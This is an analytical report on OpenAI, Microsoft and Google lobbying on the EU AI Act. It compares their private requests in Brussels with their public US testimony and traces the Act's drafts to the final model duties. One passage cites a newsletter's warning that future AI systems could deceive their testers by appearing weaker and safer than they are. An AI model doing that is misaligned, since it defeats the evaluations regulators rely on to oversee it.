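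On 11 July 2022 Google sent the Commission a paper titled *Feedback on general purpose AI systems*, which Corporate Europe Observatory later obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Google wrote that such systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that requirements such as those on data governance and transparency "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". It also complained to the Commission that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of general-purpose systems.

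Google was also concerned, according to the minutes, about an exemption that OpenAI wanted to secure. The Commission told Google that it could avoid the duties by stating that its system was not for high-risk uses. Corporate Europe Observatory does not give the reason for Google's concern. Google may have been unwilling to exclude hospitals, banks and other customers with high-risk uses because it hoped to sell its models to them.

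The evidence on Microsoft's position in 2022 is less direct. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the company sent the Czech government an open letter, and quotes a passage denying that the Act needed "a specific section" for general-purpose systems. The same passage appears in the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (2022), dated 7 November. The confederation's AI platform sent that letter on behalf of itself and the companies that signed it, and its text does not mention Microsoft. Microsoft may have supported the letter or written separately in the same terms, but not every sentence can safely be attributed to the company.

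The letter contains the fullest version of the industry's argument. The confederation wrote that a maker of general-purpose software could not foresee the hundreds or thousands of products that others might build with it, and so could not comply with rules that depended on a product's purpose. It argued that the company that chose the purpose should count as the provider and carry the legal duties. That company could use a contract to ask the software's maker for any information it needed. The confederation accepted that the Act might encourage such cooperation but did not want it to "be turned into an obligation".

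That proposal works best when the two companies have equal bargaining power. A large bank can refuse to buy a model unless its maker hands over the test results. A small recruitment firm that rents the same model on standard terms probably cannot, and would still be responsible if its CV tool discriminated against women. The confederation answered that makers had a commercial interest in helping customers comply. It also suggested giving deployers the right to demand a written agreement, but only where the maker had agreed to supply its system for a high-risk use.

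### What Microsoft and Google asked for on foundation models

At a meeting in March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft again asked the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to minutes obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory. The group reports that OpenAI had made the same argument to the EU shortly before it released ChatGPT. Van Sparrentak recalled that members of Microsoft's ethics team, whom she met that month, preferred voluntary commitments to mandatory ones.

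In June 2023 the Parliament settled on a compromise. General-purpose systems would not be considered high-risk by default, but makers of foundation models would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to disclose that content came from AI and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

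During the trilogues, Microsoft and Google sent several position papers to member states' governments. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained the papers through requests to the Swedish government and published them with its November report. In early September Microsoft welcomed the Parliament's "more targeted approach", which it preferred to the Council's version, but asked for several changes, including exempting foundation models that a company did not put on the market and removing references to independent experts. Without those references, a developer could more easily have relied on its own staff to check its model. Google wanted the Act to cover "only the most capable foundation models", and only when someone deployed them for high-risk uses.

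The table sets out what else the two companies requested that autumn, as Corporate Europe Observatory quotes or summarises it.

| Subject | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people that AI is involved | Limit the duty to images, audio and video | Limit the duty to deepfakes |
| Copyrighted training material | Remove the duty to disclose it, as "disproportionate and burdensome" | Remove the duty to disclose it, as "unnecessary and difficult to implement" |
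| Environmental impact | Refer to "energy efficiency" instead | Objected to the reporting duty |
| Separate rules for the most capable models (October) | Cover only these models | Reject the separate rules |

Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the request on disclosure would have exempted text, and with it much of what ChatGPT and similar products generate. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued that its systems did not need to be classified as high-risk because of the same kind of disclosure duty. Microsoft and Google did not make OpenAI's argument, so they were not contradicting themselves. But if lawmakers had granted both requests, makers of text generators would have avoided high-risk status because of a duty that no longer applied to them.

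The two companies differed most over the plan for a top tier of "very capable foundation models". In October negotiators were considering outside audits and stronger risk controls for these models. In a paper dated 13 October, Microsoft argued that the Act should deal with foundation models by "focusing only on the most capable category". A few days later Google asked negotiators to reject the tier. It compared the plan to regulating the details of how a manufacturer builds a car instead of crash-testing the finished vehicle.

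Microsoft's version would have spared the makers of less powerful models but still covered the most advanced products of Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's comparison has some merit, because testing the finished product can reveal faults that matter in use. It works less well for a model that thousands of other companies build into their own products, because each company would have to crash-test a part that only the maker can repair.

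Microsoft's paper is dated 13 October, four days before the press first reported the tiered plan. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogues. The dates and the emails the group obtained make this likely, and companies often hear of such plans from officials. The quoted sentence alone would not prove it, because Smith had already asked the US Senate in September to focus on highly capable models.

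Microsoft tried to narrow the AI Act's duties for foundation models and to weaken outside checks, but it accepted that the Act would regulate some of these models. Google wanted duties to depend on high-risk use. In Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Vranken wrote that the technology companies had privately resisted "any form of regulation of foundation models". The documents his own organisation published do not support so broad a claim, though Google's papers come closer to it than Microsoft's.

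### Trade associations and the US government

Trade associations made many of the same requests openly. On 27 September 2022, the same month as OpenAI's white paper, the software industry association BSA and nine other associations published a statement urging the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI (BSA, 2022). They said the proposals would impose "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk systems and harm open-source development. Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reports that, a year later, BSA and about 14 others asked the trilogue negotiators to focus on high-risk uses. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, also publicly objected to classing models as "highly capable" by criteria that had no clear link to risk.

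The members and sponsors of these groups were less visible than their requests. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft created BSA in 1988. Allied for Startups signed the 2022 statement on behalf of young companies, and its sponsors included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who led an association of small digital companies, said that large technology firms had approached some of its members to sign. His association advised them not to, because the changes would have moved the cost of compliance onto small companies. Allied for Startups replied that it formed its positions with its start-up members, and that the proposed duties would also affect many European start-ups.

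This is evidence of shared interests and some recruiting by large companies, but it does not prove that the sponsors dictated the text. By the autumn of 2022, officials and journalists could also read the industry's central request, which was to put the duties on whoever applies a model to a high-risk use. OpenAI's replacement wording and the detailed requests that Microsoft and Google made in 2023, such as removing independent experts, became known only when someone obtained the documents.

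The US government supported the same division of duties. In the autumn of 2022 it sent European officials a "non-paper", an unofficial document that governments use to exchange views. The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* (2022) recommended separating the responsibilities of a general-purpose system's original maker from those of companies that use it to build high-risk AI. American officials wrote that applying the risk-management duties to all makers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because makers might know little about later uses. They also wanted the EU to remove certain provisions if these forced makers to disclose trade secrets. Open Future made this position public on 24 October in *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022).

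Corporate Europe Observatory presents the non-paper as help for the technology companies and notes that the requests in it matched their priorities. The group also mentions a leaked Google strategy that included enlisting US officials to lobby the EU. But the non-paper names no company, and the group cites no document in which a company asked for it. US officials had their own reasons to write it, and much of the text is about police cooperation, technical standards and trade.

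In August 2023, the US government sent a second non-paper with suggested edits, according to Politico. One edit would have required the experts who check foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent, rather than fully. A few weeks later, Microsoft asked member states to remove the reference to independent experts altogether. Both requests would have weakened the requirement for independent experts, but the American one would have kept some outside checking. The similarity is not evidence that either side took the idea from the other.

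## Did the public and private positions contradict each other?

The public and private positions mostly did not contradict each other. The licensing that Altman described to senators was compatible with the exemption OpenAI wanted in Brussels, because they concerned different models. Google opposed special rules for models in both Washington and Brussels. Microsoft did contradict itself on one point in September 2023. In Washington, Smith accepted outside testing of advanced models while the company was asking European governments to remove a reference to independent experts.

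Two positions strictly contradict each other if no single law could satisfy both. A firm can avoid contradicting itself in this sense and still mislead people. For example, a senator who heard OpenAI ask for regulation might reasonably have assumed that it wanted new legal requirements for the products it was already selling.

The table compares what each firm supported in Washington with what it resisted in Brussels.

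| Firm and place | Legal instrument | Systems covered | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, supported in Washington | Licence or registration | Future models | Capability or computing power | The developer | A new US agency (spoken testimony only) |
| OpenAI, resisted in Brussels | High-risk duties | General-purpose systems such as GPT-3 | A possible high-risk use, or realistic output | The model's maker | National authorities |
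| Microsoft, supported in Washington | Licence | Highly capable models and their data centres | Capability | The developer and the data centre's operator | An independent oversight body |
| Microsoft, resisted in Brussels | Duties for foundation models | All foundation models, even unreleased ones | Being a foundation model | The model's maker | Still under negotiation |
| Google, supported in Washington | Rules for each sector | AI products in fields such as health | The risk of the use | Mostly the company that sells or uses the product | Existing regulators |
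| Google, resisted in Brussels | High-risk duties, later a top tier for models | General-purpose systems, later very capable models | A possible high-risk use, later capability | The model's maker | National authorities, later still under negotiation |

In both of OpenAI's rows, the duty falls on the company that makes the model. OpenAI supported such a duty in Washington and resisted one in Brussels, so its defence depends on the difference between the models each duty covered.

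### Would GPT-3 or GPT-4 have needed a licence?

Neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 would have needed a licence under the proposal in Altman's written answers of June 2023. He supported licensing for foundation models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". By then, GPT-3 was three years old and OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 for three months. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, a post that Altman and his co-founders wrote in May, likened the risks of "today's systems" to those of other internet technologies.

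This threshold is relative, so whether a model needs a licence depends on when the law takes effect. If Congress had passed the same rule at the start of 2023, GPT-4 would probably have needed a licence, since it was more capable than anything OpenAI had released before. OpenAI already applied a similar rule internally. Altman told the senators that a safety board reviewed models likely to have "significantly greater and more novel capabilities" than earlier ones, but not models comparable to existing products. A licence would have added a government decision to a review the company said it already carried out.

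The thresholds that Altman improvised at the hearing give less certain results. He named no figure for computing power, but a threshold set between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would have covered only GPT-4. His test of whether a model could help create new biological agents would almost certainly not have covered GPT-3. He also named the ability to persuade people or influence their beliefs. Read literally, that test would have covered both models, since GPT-3 could already write a persuasive advertisement. Altman cannot have intended this, because he had just told Hirono that licensing was not for current capabilities.

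High-risk status under the EU drafts would have had a much greater effect. ETCentric's *EU's AI Act Could Present Dangers for Open-Source Coders* (2022) reports that the draft's requirements for general-purpose AI in September 2022 covered risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, accuracy and cybersecurity. Full high-risk status also required human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale.

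Consider what these duties would have required of OpenAI if a recruitment firm could use GPT-3 to rank CVs:

- For risk management, OpenAI would have had to anticipate that the tool might mark down applicants with gaps for childcare, and do the same for exams, loans and every other high-risk use a customer might build.
- For data governance, it would have had to look for biases in a training set of hundreds of billions of words without knowing which ones would matter to a recruiter.
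- For accuracy, it would have had to test how well the model performed. A CV tool has one task to measure, whereas GPT-3 had no single task.
- For human oversight, it would have had to design controls for a recruiter whose screen another company had built.

The same duties would have applied to GPT-4, because none of them depended on how capable a model was. The Parliament's draft amendment on realistic text would have put both models in the high-risk category. Under the French text, OpenAI could have avoided the duties for either model by excluding high-risk uses, unless it had reason to expect misuse.

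A licence would have imposed fewer and more general duties than the high-risk rules. Altman suggested that licensees might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt "state-of-the-art security and deployment safeguards". OpenAI could do both without knowing what each customer would build. A company could therefore sincerely believe that the licence was workable and the high-risk rules were not. In mid-2023, though, the licence would not have applied to anything OpenAI sold, while the high-risk rules could have applied to its main products.

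### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI answered the charge in a statement to Time. A spokesperson said the company had, at policymakers' request, described how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft Act at the time, based on that experience. The spokesperson added that the Act had since "evolved substantially" and that OpenAI had spoken publicly about the technology's growing capabilities and use. The company also said it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

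The dates support part of this defence. OpenAI sent its white paper about two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman testified. A company may well want stricter rules after it has built a much more capable model. But OpenAI did not say in the statement whether it had dropped any of its requests. The month he testified, Altman still told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of the Act.

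There is some evidence that OpenAI's position changed. The spokesperson also told Perrigo that the company had supported the late addition of "foundation models" to the Act as a separate category, whose makers would have had their own duties, though fewer than for high-risk systems. That position is closer to what Altman told the Senate than the conditional exemption of 2022 was. But this is OpenAI's own account of its lobbying, given to a journalist who was about to publish an unflattering story, and it does not show when the company began to support the category.

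OpenAI also made some of the same arguments in public that it had made in private. In the white paper, OpenAI tied its exemption to clear limits on use and reasonable safeguards, and Altman told Durbin that liability should depend partly on the same two things. He also warned that badly designed liability rules could discourage companies from disclosing risks, which resembles the white paper's argument that the French text would encourage providers to ignore misuse. Both documents express the same view of how to divide responsibility between the maker of a model and its users.

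The white paper did not oppose regulation in principle either. OpenAI wrote that society needed "oversight and governance of AI beyond industry alone" to get the benefits of very advanced AI. The paper did not mention licensing, but no draft of the Act it discussed proposed licences for models.

### The case against OpenAI

Daniel Leufer, who worked in Brussels as an analyst for the digital rights group Access Now, reviewed the white paper at Time's request and took it to mean "trust us to self-regulate". He said that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safeguards, but refused when anyone proposed to make those safeguards "a regulatory floor", or legal minimum.

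Leufer's criticism is partly right. OpenAI wrote that it reviewed customers when they signed up, monitored and audited their applications, and could verify whether DALL-E had made an image. It called its approach to the risks of general-purpose systems "industry-leading". The exemption it drafted did not require any of these practices by name, so a competitor that did much less could have called its own measures "reasonable" and claimed the same exemption.

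But OpenAI did propose a minimum standard of sorts. A provider that never assessed how people might misuse its model would have lost the exemption and faced the duties in the French text. OpenAI also accepted a legal duty to disclose AI-generated content, and said that lawmakers could amend that article if they thought it too weak. It did not offer any outside check on whether a provider had done enough, so each company would have decided in the first instance what the legal minimum required.

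Sarah Chander, a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Perrigo that OpenAI had used AI's usefulness and public benefit to "mask" its financial interest in a weaker law. OpenAI did make this kind of argument in the white paper, which also asked for changes worth money to the company. It wrote that education and employment should be able to "benefit broadly from AI advancements", and introduced itself as a company whose non-profit board had to put social benefit first.

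"Mask" may be too strong, because OpenAI told officials in the same paper that one of its customers used GPT-3 to write job descriptions. The officials could see that OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep that use out of the high-risk category. Chander's comment is also about OpenAI's motive, and a company can have a financial interest in a change that is justified anyway. The comment does not show that the requests conflicted with Altman's testimony.

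A better case for a contradiction comes from the hearing, though neither Leufer nor Chander made that argument to Time. Ossoff asked whether the law should forbid a model from having certain capabilities or only forbid harmful acts. Altman answered that it should do both, and that there should be "limits on what a deployed model is capable of" (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Eight months earlier, OpenAI had objected to the realistic-text amendment, which classified systems by what they could produce.

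OpenAI could reply that the ability to write human-sounding text is a poor sign of danger, unlike the ability to help design a pathogen. That reply works for the biological threshold but is less convincing for Altman's persuasion threshold, because text that passes for human writing is one of the main ways a chatbot could manipulate people. Altman was improvising, so this inconsistency should not count for much, but he did not withdraw the example in his written answers.

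OpenAI was also inconsistent in public about outside audits. Blumenthal asked whether independent laboratories should test models and publish scorecards, like the nutrition labels on food. According to Hendrix, Altman called this "a great idea" and said independent audits were very important. He seems to have meant current models as well as future ones, since he went on to discuss ChatGPT's mistakes. Six days later, he and his co-founders described audits as "burdensome" for models below a significant capability threshold. They were writing about audits that a regulator requires, and Altman may have had voluntary ones in mind at the hearing, but the senators had no way of knowing that.

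OpenAI supported future regulation of more powerful models and resisted heavy duties on the models it was selling, so the charge that it asked for regulation and secretly opposed it is too simple. A fairer complaint is that its public call for regulation sounded broader than its position. Senator Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Altman was open about exempting current models when Hirono pressed him, but that part of his position was easy to miss.

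### Microsoft and outside experts

Microsoft cannot use OpenAI's defence about timing, because it sent its requests to European governments in the same weeks that Smith testified. It also needs that defence less, because much of what it told the Senate matched what it told the Europeans. Smith told the Senate that the law should put "different regulatory responsibilities on different actors". He wrote that most AI models did discrete tasks, such as translating text, and needed no new legislation. He wanted licences for a small class of highly capable models, and in October Microsoft asked EU negotiators to concentrate on the same class.

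Microsoft took a similar position in public on one of its narrower requests. It wanted the EU to require disclosure of AI-generated content only for images, audio and video. In Washington, Smith proposed to senators that people should know when AI had produced or altered "images or audiovisual content".

The public and private positions contradict each other on who should test the models. Smith agreed that developers of highly capable models may need to have both their own staff and outside experts test them extensively before release. He also supported a framework in which an independent body would conduct audits. But in Brussels, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft asked for references to independent experts to be removed from the Parliament's rules on foundation models.

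Smith's testimony gave senators the impression that Microsoft welcomed outside testing, while the company was trying to remove a legal basis for it elsewhere. Smith wrote "may need", so he had not promised to accept the requirement in every law. Microsoft might also answer that the Parliament's rules covered every foundation model, whereas Smith was discussing only the most advanced. But removing the references would have ended the requirement for the most advanced models too. Microsoft could instead have asked to keep outside experts for those models alone, which would have been consistent with his testimony.

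A second difference is less serious. Smith said that a licensing regime might require developers to notify the US authority of large training runs, so that it would know about a powerful model before its release. Microsoft wanted the EU to exempt foundation models that a company had not put on the market, so European officials would have had less information than Smith was willing to give American ones. One law could satisfy both positions by requiring only notice of the training until the company put the model on the market.

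Microsoft also seems to have changed its mind during 2023. In March it told the Commission to regulate the risk of applications "and not the technology", a principle that leaves little room for licensing models. By September Smith supported licences for model developers. GPT-4 came out in March, and Microsoft may have revised its policy after seeing what the model could do. By October it was asking for much the same in Brussels as in Washington, except on outside experts.

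### Google's consistent opposition to rules for models

Google is the easiest of the three companies to defend against the charge of contradiction. It never backed licensing, and its positions in Washington and Brussels both follow from the view that the risk comes from how a model is used.

Regulating uses of AI, as Google favoured, has weaknesses. In May, Senator Hirono told IBM's Montgomery, who also favoured this approach, that people could ask the same AI tool for a funny joke or for something that amounted to election fraud. A rule for each use would have to distinguish between these requests after the model was already available to everyone. Google may have been wrong about how to regulate such a tool, but it took the same position in both capitals.

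The remaining complaint is that Google's general statements were too vague. Pichai's statement that AI was too important not to regulate was compatible with almost any law, including one that added no duties for Google. Readers could not tell from it that Google considered some of the EU's requirements for general-purpose systems "difficult or impossible to meet". To learn that, they had to read the company's filing, which was public but which few people outside the field would have opened.

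### Support for a law that did not exist

The American and European proposals were at different stages. In May 2023 the United States had no bill to create the licensing agency Altman proposed, while the EU had a draft law with numbered articles and a timetable. A company can support a hypothetical law without hiring anyone, changing a product or delaying a release, and it will never have to do these things if Congress never acts. A pending law can bind the company within a few years, and each clause may cost it money.

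Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. Altman's support for licensing came close to this, since a company could have given his testimony whether it wanted licensing or only wanted to look responsible. Lobbying on the AI Act is more informative because a company that asks officials to delete a paragraph reveals which duty it would rather not have.

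The argument has limits. Even a sincere supporter of regulation will have more complaints about a real draft than about an idea, because detailed objections need a detailed text. Nobody had yet written a licensing law to object to. Altman's statements carried some risk for him, since he made them under oath and senators could quote them back to him later. They may also have made a licensing law slightly more likely.

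The contrast between a hypothetical law and a pending one is also weaker for OpenAI than for Microsoft. When OpenAI sent its paper in 2022, neither the Council nor the Parliament had settled its position on the EU's AI Act, which was almost two years from publication. Microsoft and Google sent their papers in autumn 2023, during the final negotiations, but the contrast doesn't fully apply to Google because it had not praised a licensing law. Smith had supported a written framework from two senators, which was more definite than anything Altman endorsed but still only an outline of a law.

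Some early critics thought Altman's licensing proposal was too vague to adopt. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, published the week of the hearing, found little sign that anyone had worked out how it would work in practice. Margot Kaminski, a legal scholar at the University of Colorado, told the newsletter she was "a little perplexed" by the proposal because it did not match existing laws. She also said courts would probably strike down a licence requirement for generating political speech with AI, because the US Constitution restricts the government's power to approve speech in advance.

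The newsletter Understanding AI also argued that if future systems could deceive people, as Altman feared, they could deceive the officials testing them by appearing weaker and safer than they were. It warned that licensing could protect companies like OpenAI and Google from new competitors, and suggested waiting a year or two before passing a major law.

These criticisms make Altman's support look less significant, since a company risks less by endorsing a plan that is far from ready. But the newsletter did not accuse him of bad faith. It attributed the vagueness to the difficulty of the problem and to his fear that very advanced AI could threaten humanity. The EU and IBM were more concerned with harm from particular uses, such as hiring and criminal justice. Someone with Altman's priorities might sincerely think that GPT-3 needed no new regulator but that a far more capable successor did.

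Blumenthal's remark about industries that favour rules in general but object to each actual one can be checked against the three firms' positions in Brussels, where each accepted at least one rule. OpenAI accepted a duty to disclose AI-generated content, Microsoft accepted duties for the most capable models, and Google accepted disclosure for deepfakes. Google's concession was the smallest, and none volunteered for the full high-risk duties.

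OpenAI later published a more detailed proposal for American regulation, but it was weaker than Altman's testimony on the most important power. In 2023 he had agreed that an agency should be able to take away a developer's licence. The federal framework that OpenAI published in June 2026 does not let the official evaluator block a model's deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Eight days later, its competitor Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed their tests. OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its position in three years, but Altman's testimony had not committed the company to keeping the earlier one.

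## Did the lobbying change the AI Act?

The companies got several of the changes they wanted, but the documents released so far do not prove that their lobbying caused any of them. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all opposed treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, and the final Act does not do so. It does put duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which the Commission's original proposal did not, so the companies ended up with more regulation than the Commission first proposed. The final rules differ in kind from those in the French draft of 2022 and are lighter for most models.

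### The drafts from April 2021 to June 2023

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 tied high-risk status to "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", so the high-risk duties did not apply to a language model without a particular purpose. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, made this explicit in November. Under its text, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), selling or using a general-purpose system "should not, as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the Act. A company that gave such a system a high-risk purpose would have become the provider and taken on the duties. Google and the Czech industry confederation asked for much the same division of duties in 2022.

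France deleted the Slovenian article and took the opposite approach. The Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022) contains France's first version, dated 13 May 2022, which covered every general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Makers would have had to meet most of the high-risk requirements, but not those on logging and human oversight, and would have checked their own compliance. Small and medium-sized companies were exempt. France said it wanted to balance duties better between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that use them in high-risk products.

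The Council kept this principle in December 2022 but postponed the details. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) applied the whole chapter of high-risk requirements, including the two that France had left out, to general-purpose systems. The requirements would take effect only after the Commission had adopted implementing acts, detailed rules that national governments help to control, to "specify and adapt the application of the requirements" to these systems. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to adopt them. Ambassadors unanimously sent the text to ministers on 18 November, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so that release cannot explain this version.

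The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 replaced the high-risk requirements with a separate article on foundation models. That article would have required the models' makers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable risks" and prevent the models from generating illegal content, Perrigo reported.

This version was only the Parliament's negotiating position, although Time called it the "final text", and the Council had not given up its own approach. On 28 November 2023, Spain, which then held the Council presidency, still proposed adapted high-risk requirements for some general-purpose systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), these would have applied to any system that customers could use directly in at least one high-risk scenario. ChatGPT would probably have qualified, since a recruiter can paste CVs into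 it. The final Act has no such rule, but OpenAI's main concern was still unresolved five months after Time reported the company's apparent success.

### The intervention of France, Germany and Italy

In October 2023 the negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with the strictest rules for the most capable models. At a technical meeting on 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked to withdraw the planned rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives walked out (*Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP). Kai Zenner, an adviser to the Parliament negotiator Axel Voss, said that as he left the room he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" (IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

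France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper on 18 November. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted a code of conduct for foundation models in place of rules in the Act. Companies would publish data sheets about their models, including the results of studies on bias, and would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code. The three governments argued that the risks lay in applications of AI rather than in the technology itself. Microsoft had made the same argument to the Commission in March. Meyer (2023) explained in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that under this approach the law would cover, for example, OpenAI's ChatGPT application but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

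France and Germany were thinking largely of their own companies. Mistral, a French start-up founded in May 2023, raised €105 million within four weeks. It had 18 employees when Corporate Europe Observatory wrote about it that autumn. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was a founding adviser and led its lobbying. He wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. Germany had Aleph Alpha, whose investors included the software company SAP and the engineering group Bosch. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" of general-purpose AI after a meeting with French and Italian officials and industry representatives in October.

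Vranken wrote in Social Europe that O "played a key role" in turning the French government against rules for foundation models. Vranken, a campaigner, cites no document for this, but the claim is consistent with the governments' own arguments. IAPP reports that France and Germany objected that the Act would harm companies such as Mistral. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, publicly criticised O for lobbying on his former portfolio.

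There is less evidence that American companies were behind the intervention. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, and that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had invested in Mistral. These ties do not show that anyone at Google asked for the French position. Mistral also competed with Google and OpenAI and had its own reasons to avoid the cost of complying.

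The three governments failed in their main aim. Voss answered that the Parliament could not accept their proposal, and the final Act contains binding duties for models. The three may still have won concessions. Spain assured the other governments on 28 November that its compromise contained "only very limited obligations", which companies could meet by following codes of practice. It also asked the governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no systemic risk. This suited Mistral, which had released its first model for anyone to download. The final Act includes the codes and a version of the exemption.

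Some rules became stricter in the last days of the negotiations. Spain's draft had set the threshold for the most demanding tier at 10^26 training operations. A later draft, the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from a file dated 6 December, lowered it to 10^25. It also required makers of models in that tier to carry out adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December.

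### The duties that the final Act puts on models

Regulation 2024/1689, as the Act is officially known, applies its model rules to any AI model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Every provider of such a model must do four things:

1. Keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, for the authorities.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits.
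3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. If it does, the provider must also evaluate and adversarially test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and hacking.

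The law presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common approximation for language models is six operations for each parameter (a number that training adjusts) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens:

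6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10^23 operations

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, so only the basic duties would have applied to GPT-3. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10^25. If they are right, GPT-4 was above the threshold the negotiators chose but below the one in Spain's draft. Spain's draft might still have brought in GPT-4 through a second test, which presumed that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had a significant impact on the market.

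A model that meets the threshold is only presumed to belong in the group. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

For the CV tool, the model's maker must tell the recruitment firm what the model can and cannot do. It does not have to test the model on job applicants or work out in advance how a recruiter might misuse it, which the French draft could have required. The companies therefore kept the high-risk duties from applying to the model, but the law still covers it.

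### What happened to OpenAI's requests

The table compares the requests in OpenAI's white paper of September 2022 with the Act as the EU published it in July 2024.

| OpenAI's request | What the final Act does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt makers of general-purpose systems that exclude high-risk uses, study misuse and take reasonable measures against it | Drops the duties from which OpenAI wanted an exemption and creates separate duties for models | Overtaken by a new approach |
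| Delete the amendment on realistic text, audio and video, and rely on disclosure | Does not treat realistic output as high-risk, but requires providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, so that software can detect it | Granted |
| Exempt safety updates from new conformity assessments | Exempts changes that the provider planned for in its first assessment, but not safety updates in general | Mostly refused |
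| Limit the recruitment entry to systems that make decisions about people | Covers systems that place "targeted job advertisements", filter applications or evaluate candidates | Granted for writing job descriptions, refused for ranking applicants |
| Keep tools that draft exam questions out of the education entry | Covers admission, the evaluation of learning and the monitoring of tests, among other uses | Granted in effect |
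| Let the Commission add high-risk uses quickly and remove those that prove safe | Lets the Commission do both, under set conditions | Largely granted |

OpenAI's most important request, the first in the table, did not become law in the form it proposed. Article 25 lets suppliers opt out if they clearly rule out high-risk uses. This opt-out has no condition about misuse, so it is more generous than OpenAI's draft in that respect. But it covers a much smaller duty than OpenAI's would have, and the maker of a general-purpose model still has to inform the companies that build on the model.

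The Act also contains an exemption that OpenAI did not specifically request but that serves a similar purpose. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing for an assessment that a person will make. The provider decides whether its system qualifies and must document its reasons. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption would not normally cover a tool that scores job applicants.

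Daniel Leufer of Access Now told Perrigo that an exemption of this kind "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". It resembles OpenAI's proposal in the white paper that Annex III focus on uses with "a material impact" on a person's opportunities in work or education. Perrigo writes that lawmakers added the exemption after OpenAI shared its concerns in September 2022, but the idea is older than that.

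On 20 July 2022 the Czech government, which had just taken over the chair of the Council, was due to present a draft that made high-risk status depend partly on whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to a human decision. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s powers* reports that several governments had worried about catching harmless systems, and that the Czechs drew on work by the OECD and an EU expert group. OpenAI's white paper cites another change in this draft, so OpenAI knew about it. The draft also included the power to remove uses from Annex III, so OpenAI was supporting an existing proposal there too.

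The Czech idea probably did not come from OpenAI's meeting with Commission officials on 16 June 2022. Czech officials were already asking governments the next day, in an options paper dated 17 June (Council of the EU, 2022), whether to delete, add or "sharpen" entries in Annex III. They also worked for a different institution from the officials OpenAI had met.

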